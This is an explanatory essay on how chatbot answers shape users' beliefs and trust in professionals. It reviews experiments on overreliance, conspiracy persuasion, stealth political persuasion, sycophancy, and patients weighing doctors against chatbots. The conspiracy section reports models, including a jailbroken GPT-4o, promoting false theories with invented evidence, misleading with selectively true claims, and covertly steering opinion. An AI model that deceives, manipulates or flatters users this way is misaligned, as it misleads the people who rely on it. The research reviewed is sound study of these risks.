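For a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, a/(1−a) is 9, so she has to correct errors at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right answers. The requirement becomes much harder to meet as chatbots improve:

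| Chatbot's accuracy (%) | s must exceed | Largest f at which checking can pay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | f | 100 |
| 80 | 4f | 25 |
| 90 | 9f | 11.1 |
| 95 | 19f | 5.3 |
| 99 | 99f | 1.0 |

The last column assumes that the user catches every error. If a chatbot is right 99% of the time, even this user would lower her accuracy by also rejecting more than one right answer in a hundred.

The participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments fell far short of this. In the first experiment, they rejected 20.2% of wrong answers and 7.3% of right ones, a ratio of less than 3. This was still better than accepting everything, because the chatbot was right only half the time. If they had rejected answers at the same rates when the chatbot was right 90% of the time, they would have corrected at most two errors in every hundred answers and replaced between six and seven right answers with wrong ones, so their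 accuracy would have been about 85% instead of 90%. Even the participants who received bonuses and feedback, who corrected 37.1% of errors and rejected 7.8% of right answers, would have done better to accept everything once the chatbot's accuracy was above about 83%. However, participants might have become less suspicious of a chatbot that was usually right.

The objection is reasonable, and it applies to the experiments themselves. A participant in the first experiment who accepted every answer would have scored about 50%, slightly more than people scored on their own. Participants who expected ChatGPT to be as accurate as it usually is had even more reason to accept its answers. Users who often accept wrong answers are therefore not necessarily being foolish.

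The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, however. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, the condition becomes

$$s > \frac{a}{k\,(1-a)}\, f$$

A drug dose is worth checking even when the chatbot is right 99% of the time. If accepting a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, checking reduces harm overall as long as the share of wrong answers users reject is more than 0.99 times the share of right answers they reject. In a pub quiz, where the two mistakes are about equally bad, it would have to be more than about 99 times as large.

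How a user checks answers also matters. Shaw and Nave's participants could only think harder about a puzzle designed to mislead them. Someone who reads the official leaflet might catch 95% of a chatbot's errors while rejecting 1% of its right answers. If all mistakes count the same, checking a chatbot that is 90% accurate does more good than harm when the user catches more than 9% of its errors, which the leaflet reader easily does. At 99% accuracy, the user has to catch more than 99% of errors, so even checking the leaflet would do very slightly more harm than good.

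She can also check only some of the answers. Suppose four fifths of her questions are about well-documented facts, which a chatbot gets right 98% of the time, and the rest are about obscure ones, which it gets right 58% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If she is as good at checking as the participants with bonuses and feedback, checking every answer will lower her accuracy to about 87%, while checking only the obscure ones will raise it to about 92%. She would miss this gain if she always deferred because the chatbot is usually right. To get it, she has to know where the chatbot is weak.

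Users rarely know how accurate a chatbot's answers to their questions are, and published test scores can badly mislead them. A patient might reasonably defer to a model after reading that it identifies conditions in 94.9% of cases, but that was its accuracy with a doctor's full description, and she needs to know its accuracy with what she types. The model's accuracy was evidently much lower for participants in the study by Bean and colleagues, who couldn't tell this from its answers.

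If chatbots become more accurate on the questions people actually ask, overreliance may rise while false belief falls. A user who corrects 20% of the errors of a 90% accurate chatbot is left with eight wrong answers in a hundred, not counting any right answers she rejects. If she stops checking when its accuracy reaches 99%, she will accept all of its errors, or one wrong answer in a hundred.

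## How conversations with chatbots change beliefs

A user can accept a chatbot's answer about something she has never considered without giving up any belief. Changing a view she already holds should be harder, especially if she has reasons for it. Psychologists have often treated conspiracy theories as an extreme case of views that are hard to change. Experiments with chatbots have cast doubt on a common explanation, which is that people believe these theories because they satisfy a need, such as a need for certainty or for feeling unique, so contrary evidence has little effect. The experiments have also shown that much the same method can lead people into false beliefs.

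### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier attempts to reduce such beliefs had failed because they offered general rebuttals to people who had specific evidence in mind. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then received each participant's reasons and an instruction to argue against the theory. The conversation had three rounds and lasted about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated topic.

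In the originally published results, the conversations lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the control conversations in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Their average belief had not risen two months later. In September 2026, the researchers corrected their data set, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but the average reduction is still about 20% of the original belief.

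The chatbot did this almost entirely with true statements. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false.

### Why the conversations work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested whether participants changed their minds because they deferred to a machine that seemed impartial, liked a polite conversation partner, or found the evidence convincing. The study removed features of the conversation one at a time. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4 and 1,290 conspiracy believers, the ordinary conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. In those conversations, the model used stories and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who believed in a 9/11 plot to think of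 the victims.

No other change made a detectable difference. The conversations still lowered belief when the researchers warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the model to inform rather than persuade. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single message answering the participant's reasons lowered it by 11.8, while a conversation about something else lowered it by 1.4.

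A chatbot apparently doesn't need much credibility to change a belief. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the conversations still lowered belief by 10.7 points among those whose trust was one standard deviation below average. *Just the Facts* also cites an experiment in which participants thought they were talking to a human expert, and their beliefs fell by a similar amount.

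In Goldman's terms, the participants were responding to the arguments, not to the source's standing. But they could seldom verify the premises. For example, the chatbot claimed that, according to an American standards institute, the steel in the World Trade Center had reached up to 1,000°C. A believer can see why that would matter but has to take the figure on trust, and a false figure would seem just as relevant.

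It is less clear how much the tailoring contributes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results on personalisation. One team found that messages matched to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects. But answering the reasons someone has just given is a different kind of tailoring, and no condition in *Just the Facts* removed it.

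### Talking people into them

If people respond to claims they can't check, a chatbot should also be able to mislead them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75, which left room for movement in both directions. The chatbot then argued for the theory with a random half of the participants and against it with the rest. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

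The first experiment used a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, from which the researchers had removed virtually all safeguards. The second used the standard version, and in the third the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used newer models with their ordinary safeguards. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

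| Change in belief (points out of 100) | Chatbot argued for the theory | Chatbot argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, jailbroken | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the instruction to be truthful, these models were about as good at spreading the theories as at refuting them. One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied invented evidence, the participant was 99% confident.

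In the first experiment, large shifts in belief were more often towards the truth, which the averages do not show. Of the people who heard arguments against their theory, 16% moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced a small shift, from doubt to thinking the theory might have some truth to it.

A larger difference appeared in the fourth experiment, when the researchers asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After participants heard arguments against the theory, the share willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. Arguments for the theory raised the share willing to post in its favour by at most 8.8 points, an increase that could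 be due to chance. People may be more cautious about what they say in public than about what they believe. However, the experiment measured only what participants intended to do, because nobody posted anything.

In the first two experiments, participants preferred the chatbot that misled them. They rated its arguments as stronger, thought it gave them more new information and found it less adversarial. In the first experiment, their trust in AI also rose slightly more after talking to it (0.52 points on a seven-point scale) than after talking to the other chatbot (0.37 points). The researchers suggest that participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the chatbot that argued for a theory supported their judgment, while the other challenged it.

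### Safeguards and corrections

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. When instructed to promote the theory, the standard version tried to do so in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the jailbroken version. By contrast, instructing the model to be truthful cut the effect of promoting theories by roughly two thirds and left the effect of refuting them about the same.

Part of this reduction came from conversations in which the model did not promote the theory as instructed. This happened 14.8% of the time, often because the model began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect, although only 5.9% of its supporting claims were false.

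Costello, Pelrine and colleagues compare this to paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. A model could, for example, accurately list a government's past secret programmes and leave out all the evidence against the one in question. A user who checked each claim would find nothing wrong. This limits what fact-checking can achieve, and means a low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee an honest argument.

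In the fourth experiment, GPT-5.2 usually resisted instructions to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, so belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied between 88% and 97% of the time. A company can therefore train a capable model to resist such instructions, but most leading models still followed them in early 2026. All four companies have since released newer models, which would need their own tests.

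The new beliefs were also easy to reverse. After each conversation promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second chatbot rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the start. The participant who had been 99% confident about the chemicals finished at 10%.

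These corrections had advantages they would rarely have outside an experiment. They came within minutes, the second chatbot had the full transcript, and the researchers admitted the deception. An ordinary user misled by a chatbot usually doesn't know there is anything to correct.

### Volume and accuracy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders on ten British policy questions. The models moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a non-political chat. Elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing.

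The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the models were no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

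In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, roughly halving the length of the replies didn't detectably weaken the effect. But that experiment cut the number of claims by only a third and could reliably detect only a loss of more than half the effect. The limits Hackenburg and colleagues imposed cut the number of claims by two thirds, and the models lost about 30% of their effect. Both results are possible if extra claims help somewhat but the most relevant ones produce most of the effect.

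Accuracy seems to matter less to persuasion than one would hope. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. That comparison is weak evidence, because a persuader who makes more claims will usually also make a larger number of accurate ones. More directly, participants could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of false claims correlated only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

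Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the effect showed no sign of fading after two months. The longer interval might explain the difference, or the subject might, because people probably keep hearing arguments about government policy but may hear few about a conspiracy theory they believe.

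### Persuasion in ordinary use

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss a subject that the researchers had chosen or asked for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they told it to argue covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, and to raise the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening.

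After eight weeks, the covert effort had moved opinion on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. Measured as support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert effort shifted about 1% of people, though the true effect could easily be zero, and the open conversation shifted 21%.

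One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned. To estimate the effect on those it did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who encountered the assigned argument:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

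This is still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity explains only part of the difference. The remarks were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably, and these discussions moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. A similar approach therefore had more effect when people were discussing the subject.

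Participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased when it covertly tried to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot pushed harder would probably persuade more users but also drive more of them away.

These results are reassuring about companies that try to slip political arguments into unrelated conversations, but less so about wrong answers on subjects that users raise themselves. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe has chosen the topic and will probably read the whole answer, which makes her more like the participants who had the open conversation. But her chatbot, unlike theirs, does not normally have instructions to change her mind.

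### What people learn

Chatbots can also make people's beliefs more accurate, even when they aren't being used to persuade. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, asked 1,147 people in Britain to research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral, and the others used a search engine. Participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about all four subjects before and after their research, so the two subjects they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

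Researching political topics made people agree more with true statements and less with false ones, and the improvement was almost the same with a chatbot as with search. This was true for each of the three models. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search users. Search is a useful comparison because many of these people would otherwise use it. Using a chatbot instead of search did not leave them worse informed, at least on well-covered political subjects, even with models that are now old.

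The evidence on correcting false beliefs is broader. In nine trials covered by a review that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI about conspiracy theories reduced belief in them by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. For comparison, the open conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36.

### When the chatbot agrees

A chatbot can also affect beliefs by agreeing with the user. Sycophancy can do harm even when the chatbot says nothing false, because the user may take its agreement as independent confirmation of her view. Suppose she is 60% confident that her landlord has broken the law, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and a chatbot agrees with her. If she treats it as an independent expert who says yes to 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, she should multiply her odds by 4, which gives 6 to 1, or about 86% confidence. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether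 or not she was right, its agreement is no evidence for her view, like the disciple's in Goldman's example. Her confidence should have stayed at 60% instead of rising to 86%.

Luettgau and colleagues tested for this kind of harm in a further experiment by telling GPT-4o to support participants' existing beliefs about the subject they were researching. This had no detectable effect on belief in true or false statements compared with using ordinary GPT-4o.

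This result is some reason to doubt that a short sycophantic conversation does much damage to factual knowledge. It doesn't show whether sycophancy makes people too sure of themselves, because the experiment measured agreement with statements, not how confident participants were in their views. The average might also stay the same if supporters and opponents of immigration each became more convinced, since they would move in opposite directions. Instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive made no difference either. Similar instructions had large effects in other experiments, so the method may not have been very sensitive.

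Shaw and Nave found that having a chatbot made people more confident. But their chatbot gave its own answers rather than echoing the user's, so the result does not isolate the effect of a chatbot agreeing with the user.

### How phrasing changes the response

Models can also make the opposite mistake and fact-check a user who didn't ask for it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, even when X is false. A model that answers no has probably checked the claim instead of reporting what the user believes.

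How often this happened depended heavily on the verb. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember" and 49 with "I am certain". With "I seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often when the claim was false. Telling the models not to fact-check raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7% for verbs such as "believe" and "think", which supports the explanation that they were answering the wrong question.

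These were multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how often a model would correct a false belief in an ordinary conversation. The ten models were also fairly small, with downloadable weights, and the leading chatbots may behave differently. But the results suggest that a model's response to a false belief can depend on how the user words it. There was no simple pattern, since wording that expressed a vague memory and wording that expressed complete certainty both produced large gaps. A user who wants to know whether a belief is true can ask directly. When Nguyen and Salim asked "Is it true that X?", even Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered correctly for 83% of the false claims.

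## How chatbots affect the credibility of the professionals they compete with

When a chatbot and a doctor give a patient incompatible answers about her illness, believing the chatbot means disbelieving the doctor, and may make her trust the doctor less. If the two agree, she has more reason to believe both. The chatbot's effect on the doctor's credibility therefore depends on how often they agree and how reliable she thinks the chatbot is.

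### When a doctor and a chatbot disagree

Suppose she wants to know whether a mole needs to come off, so there are only two possible answers. On questions like this, her doctor is right 85% of the time and her chatbot 80%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely than usual to be wrong when the chatbot is wrong. The doctor alone is right on 17% of questions (0.85 × 0.20), and the chatbot alone on 12% (0.15 × 0.80). They therefore disagree on 29% of questions, and the doctor is right on 17/29 of these, or 59%. If d is the doctor's accuracy and c the chatbot's, then

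$$P(\text{doctor right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{d(1-c)}{d(1-c) + (1-d)c}$$

They agree on 71% of questions (both right on 68% and both wrong on 3%), so when they agree, their answer is right 96% of the time (68/71).

Now suppose the patient thinks that the chatbot is right 95% of the time. Her opinion of the doctor in general is the same as before, but in a disagreement the formula gives him only a 23% chance of being right (0.0425/0.185). He is still more likely to be right than the chatbot, and she now thinks he is probably wrong. A patient who underrates the chatbot makes the opposite mistake and gives the doctor too much credit in a disagreement:

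| Patient's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy (%) | Doctor right if they disagree (%) | Doctor right if they agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 79 | 89 |
| 80 (correct) | 59 | 96 |
| 95 | 23 | 99 |

Overrating the chatbot also raises the patient's confidence in the doctor when the two agree, but only from 96% to 99%. Averaged over all questions, the patient's confidence in the doctor's answers falls from 85% to 77% (0.29 × 0.23 + 0.71 × 0.99).

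Over time, she may also come to think less of the doctor in general. If she compares their answers to many questions, she will find that they disagree 29% of the time. She would expect only 18.5% if the chatbot were right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%. The expected rate of disagreement is c + d − 2cd, where c is the chatbot's accuracy and d is the doctor's. If she is certain that c is 95%, she can explain the extra disagreements only by lowering d to about 73%. The next time they disagree, she will give the doctor a 13% chance of being right.

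In practice, a doctor's errors and a chatbot's are unlikely to be independent. Doctors and chatbots learn from many of the same textbooks, and both depend on what the patient tells them. If the patient forgets to mention a symptom, both may make the same mistake. The next table keeps their accuracy at 85% and 80% and varies how often both are wrong.

| Questions on which both are wrong (%) | Doctor right if they disagree (%) | Doctor right if they agree (%) |
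|---|---|---|
| 3 (independent errors) | 59 | 96 |
| 9 | 65 | 89 |
| 15 (every error the doctor makes) | 100 | 84 |

The more errors a doctor and a chatbot have in common, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. When they disagree, the more accurate of the two is also more likely to be right if they have more errors in common, because it makes a smaller proportion of the remaining errors. A patient who wrongly thinks the chatbot is more accurate will therefore trust the doctor even less in a disagreement if she realises that their errors overlap.

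Many medical questions have more than two possible answers, so when a doctor and a chatbot disagree about the cause of a headache, both may be wrong. If they independently name the same cause out of twenty, their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right than agreement on a yes-or-no question would be, because they would seldom pick the same wrong cause by chance.

If the chatbot were right 95% of the time, 23% would be the correct figure, and a patient who kept siding with her doctor would be giving him a credibility excess. This is a realistic possibility. The magazine Cancer Health describes an April 2026 study in which OpenAI's o1, now an old model, outperformed experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency-room patients. But as Bean and colleagues found, a chatbot can do far worse with what a patient types in than with a complete case description. A doctor can examine the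 patient and ask about what she left out.

### Rating answers without knowing who wrote them

To test whether people believe chatbots more than professionals, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed people medical answers from both and hid the source. They reported the study in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), and an earlier version, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the details. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Based on accuracy ratings from four physicians, they classed 56% of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

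About 300 people took part in three experiments, but participants rated answers without being told a source in only one. The 96 people in that experiment each read ten questions with one answer to each, drawn from a pool of 30 doctors' answers, 30 accurate AI answers and 30 inaccurate AI answers. In another experiment, 98 people tried to tell which answers came from doctors and did no better than chance.

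| Average rating, source hidden | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid (%) | 81 | 95 | 87 |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Easy to understand (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors', and the small differences in the table could be due to chance. They said they were about equally likely to follow all three kinds of advice.

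Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust inaccurate AI advice as much as a doctor's. This is true of the study's ratings, but it sounds worse than it is. An answer could count as low accuracy even if no physician called it wrong, because three ratings of "maybe" and one of "yes" were enough. The physicians who gave these ratings also knew that they were judging AI answers. Six other physicians, who rated the answers without knowing the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the doctors. Participants who trusted the two about equally may therefore have been roughly right.

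The doctors' answers were also a poor sample of what doctors can do. One reply on how to tape an athlete's fingers has several spelling mistakes and an unclosed bracket. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI generated medical advice* points out that doctors usually answer on such forums voluntarily and were probably trying to be useful rather than thorough. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which may have made the doctors seem somewhat less credible.

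A stronger model would presumably give fewer inaccurate answers. People would then have better reason to trust its answers, but they wouldn't find a doctor's hurried reply any more convincing.

### What a professional's name adds

Patients usually know whether they are hearing from a doctor or a chatbot. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, separated the effect of the text from the effect of the name on it. They used 65 medical questions from the online forum Reddit, each with a physician's answer and one from ChatGPT, all collected for a 2023 study. Each of 1,454 Americans read one answer, and the researchers told them, truthfully or not, that a physician or a chatbot had written it. Average trust on a scale from 1 to 5 was:

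| | Said to be by a physician | Said to be by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT | 3.94 | 3.58 |
| Written by a physician | 3.12 | 2.76 |

In this experiment, the physician's name raised trust in either text by 0.36 points, but ChatGPT's text raised it by more than twice as much, 0.82 points, under either name. Trust was therefore higher among people who knew they were reading a chatbot's answer (3.58) than among people who knew they were reading a physician's (3.12).

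These were forum replies too. Research assistants who didn't know who had written each reply rated the physicians' replies 2.42 out of 3 for seeming hurried, against 1.11 for ChatGPT's. ChatGPT's replies were also better structured and contained more medical information. Nobody measured whether the answers were right. Another weakness is that the comparison of names included only participants who correctly recalled who had supposedly written the answer and passed other checks. It covers 978 people who thought they had read a physician's reply and only 476 who thought they had read a chatbot's. If the checks removed more people from the chatbot groups, those who remained may have differed in how much they trusted chatbots.

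In their third experiment, with 100 people, Shekar and colleagues also varied the stated author of the answers. Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them than when told that an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI, had. The stated author made no detectable difference to their trust in inaccurate AI answers, but only about a third of the participants were given each label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

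The results for lawyers are similar, though the chatbot's advantage is smaller. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 short British cases on traffic, planning and property law, based on the kind of questions people ask online. Both GPT-4o and lawyers, the researchers' term for practising or academic experts in the relevant field, answered each case. Participants then rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

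| Confidence in acting on the advice (1–9) | GPT-4o | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Source hidden, first experiment (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Source hidden, second experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |
| Source named (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |

Participants preferred GPT-4o's advice to the lawyers' when they didn't know who had written it, but when they did know, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Naming the source seems to have helped the lawyers more than it helped GPT-4o. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance, so some participants who weren't told the source may have recognised GPT-4o's style and preferred it anyway.

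The ratings measure persuasion, not accuracy. In at least one case, the lawyer clearly understood the problem better. A user wrote that his father had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o treated this as the name of a real statute and explained what it prohibited. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and described the likely fine. But the lawyer began by questioning whether the father had been driving a car at all, since the user had said his father "rode" over a speed bump. A careful professional may have to question a client's account before answering, and a client who doesn't see why may find the chatbot's smoother answer more convincing.

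### Which sources people say they trust

In surveys, people still say they trust experts more than chatbots. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 British adults in December 2025 how much they trusted the accuracy of information from six sources on subjects such as health and law. On health, 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat and 18% very much. On legal matters, the figures were 69% and 19%. People trusted experts, search engines, and friends and family more on both subjects.

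Journalists did worse than other professionals. People trusted chatbots more than newspapers and television on all six subjects in the survey, including elections and climate change. The survey has no figures from before chatbots became popular, so it can't show whether chatbots reduced journalists' credibility. A chatbot that searches the web may be repeating what a newspaper reported, in which case some readers believe a journalist's work more when a chatbot presents it without her name.

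People who used chatbots at least weekly had three to five times the odds of trusting them, depending on the subject. Use may increase trust, or people who already trust chatbots may use them more. The respondents came from an online panel, and 93% had used a chatbot, so trust in chatbots is probably lower among the British public as a whole.

A professional can also lose clients to a chatbot without losing any credibility. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over one they trust more but can't easily reach. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tenancy at midnight may still think a solicitor would give a better answer.

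### A second opinion from an AI

The calculation predicts that a doctor's credibility will rise when a chatbot agrees with him and fall when it disagrees. *When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 135 American adults. Each had a short online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", who recommended cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. Dr. Alex then offered to consult an AI assistant called CareBot, which agreed or disagreed with the recommendation.

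When CareBot disagreed with the doctor, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain, and this was associated with lower trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the doctor's recommendation more credible but thought the doctor lazier. This perceived laziness is one form of the penalty that professionals can face for using AI. The university's press article, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026), links the perceived laziness to disagreement, but the paper's abstract links it to agreement.

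Tutella also reports that disagreement created more uncertainty among people who believed machines are more accurate and objective than humans. This fits the calculation, in which the doctor loses more credibility the more reliable the patient thinks the chatbot is.

However, Dr. Alex was a chatbot. The researchers instructed a language model to play a doctor because they could not get human doctors to treat every participant the same way. The experiment therefore measured how people reacted when one program contradicted another that was playing a human doctor. More than half of the participants found Dr. Alex human-like, and the effects appeared only among them. This is some reason to expect similar reactions to a human doctor, but participants had only just met Dr. Alex, while a patient who has known her doctor for ten years can weigh that doctor's track record against one contrary opinion.

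The design also can't show whether participants were right to lose trust. The researchers decided whether CareBot would agree, so its opinion wasn't evidence about which treatment suited the participant. A participant who didn't know this could reasonably treat the opinion as evidence, and if CareBot had been competent to give one, its disagreement should have lowered her confidence in the recommendation.

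Cheng Chen, the first author, suggests that doctors could report a disagreement with the AI indirectly, by saying that one of their tools had raised a few points worth exploring. That might protect trust in the doctor, whether or not the doctor was right. Her co-author Shyam Sundar recommends explaining why the AI might disagree, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients. That would give the patient some basis for deciding which of the two to believe.

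### Chatbot answers in the consulting room

Most evidence about real consultations comes from doctors' and patients' own reports. For *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (2026), Kim, An and colleagues surveyed South Korean psychiatrists in late 2025, and 218 of them described an experience with generative AI in their work. Some had patients who checked their advice against a chatbot's, asked for drugs it had recommended or compared its replies with the therapist's. The researchers call the chatbot in such cases a "competing interpretive reference point". The psychiatrists reported that patients' trust sometimes grew when the chatbot agreed with the clinician, and that disagreement sometimes damaged both trust and treatment.

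One psychiatrist recalled a patient who arrived angry because ChatGPT had given a different diagnosis from the patient's regular psychiatrist, whom the patient no longer trusted. The regular psychiatrist turned out to be right. The patient had told ChatGPT only about the symptoms they acknowledged having, so its answer may have been reasonable, but the patient didn't realize that the psychiatrist had better information. This is close to the 23% case in the calculation and shows how a patient can come to overrate a chatbot.

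Other patients used chatbots in ways that helped the psychiatrist. One regularly discussed her concerns with an AI, summarised the conversations and asked the psychiatrist what he thought of them. He considered this an efficient use of a short appointment. Another came to the clinic because an AI had advised it. The survey doesn't show how common either kind of experience is, because the researchers asked for memorable events. The patients also didn't give their side.

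In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ding and Wang (2026) report more positive views among patients. They interviewed 48 Chinese adults, most of them under 30, who had asked an AI about their health. Most said this had strengthened their trust in doctors or left it unchanged. One participant with stomach pain had feared a virus that was in the news, but the AI and the doctor both blamed recent meals, and the participant trusted the doctor more as a result. Others used an AI after an appointment to understand why the doctor had ordered a test or drug, and some became less suspicious of overprescribing.

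A chatbot can also help a patient disagree with a professional without rejecting him. A participant with inflamed gums learned from an AI that rinsing them might relieve the pain. When the dentist recommended pulling the tooth, the participant asked to try rinsing first, and the dentist agreed. The AI didn't need more credibility than the dentist to be useful, because the participant used it to find a question for the dentist to answer.

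Only one interview involved a serious conflict that damaged trust. An AI had suggested that a participant's radiating pain might be shingles, but the first doctor saw no rash and recommended a breast examination. The examination found nothing, a second doctor confirmed that shingles could cause such pain, and the participant lost some trust in the first doctor. That may have been unfair, because an examination to rule out a serious illness can be sensible even if it finds nothing. The loss of trust was limited to the first doctor, since the participant had gone to another doctor to settle the matter.

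Doctors may not know that they are competing with a chatbot. Many of Ding and Wang's participants presented what they had learned from an AI as their own idea, because they worried that the doctor would feel distrusted. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, found signs of the same reluctance in Poland. Of 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit, 82.5% said they had not told a doctor about it. Of 235 who said this and had never skipped a visit on an AI's advice, 86% said they feared a bad reaction and 75% said they didn't want to undermine the doctor's authority.

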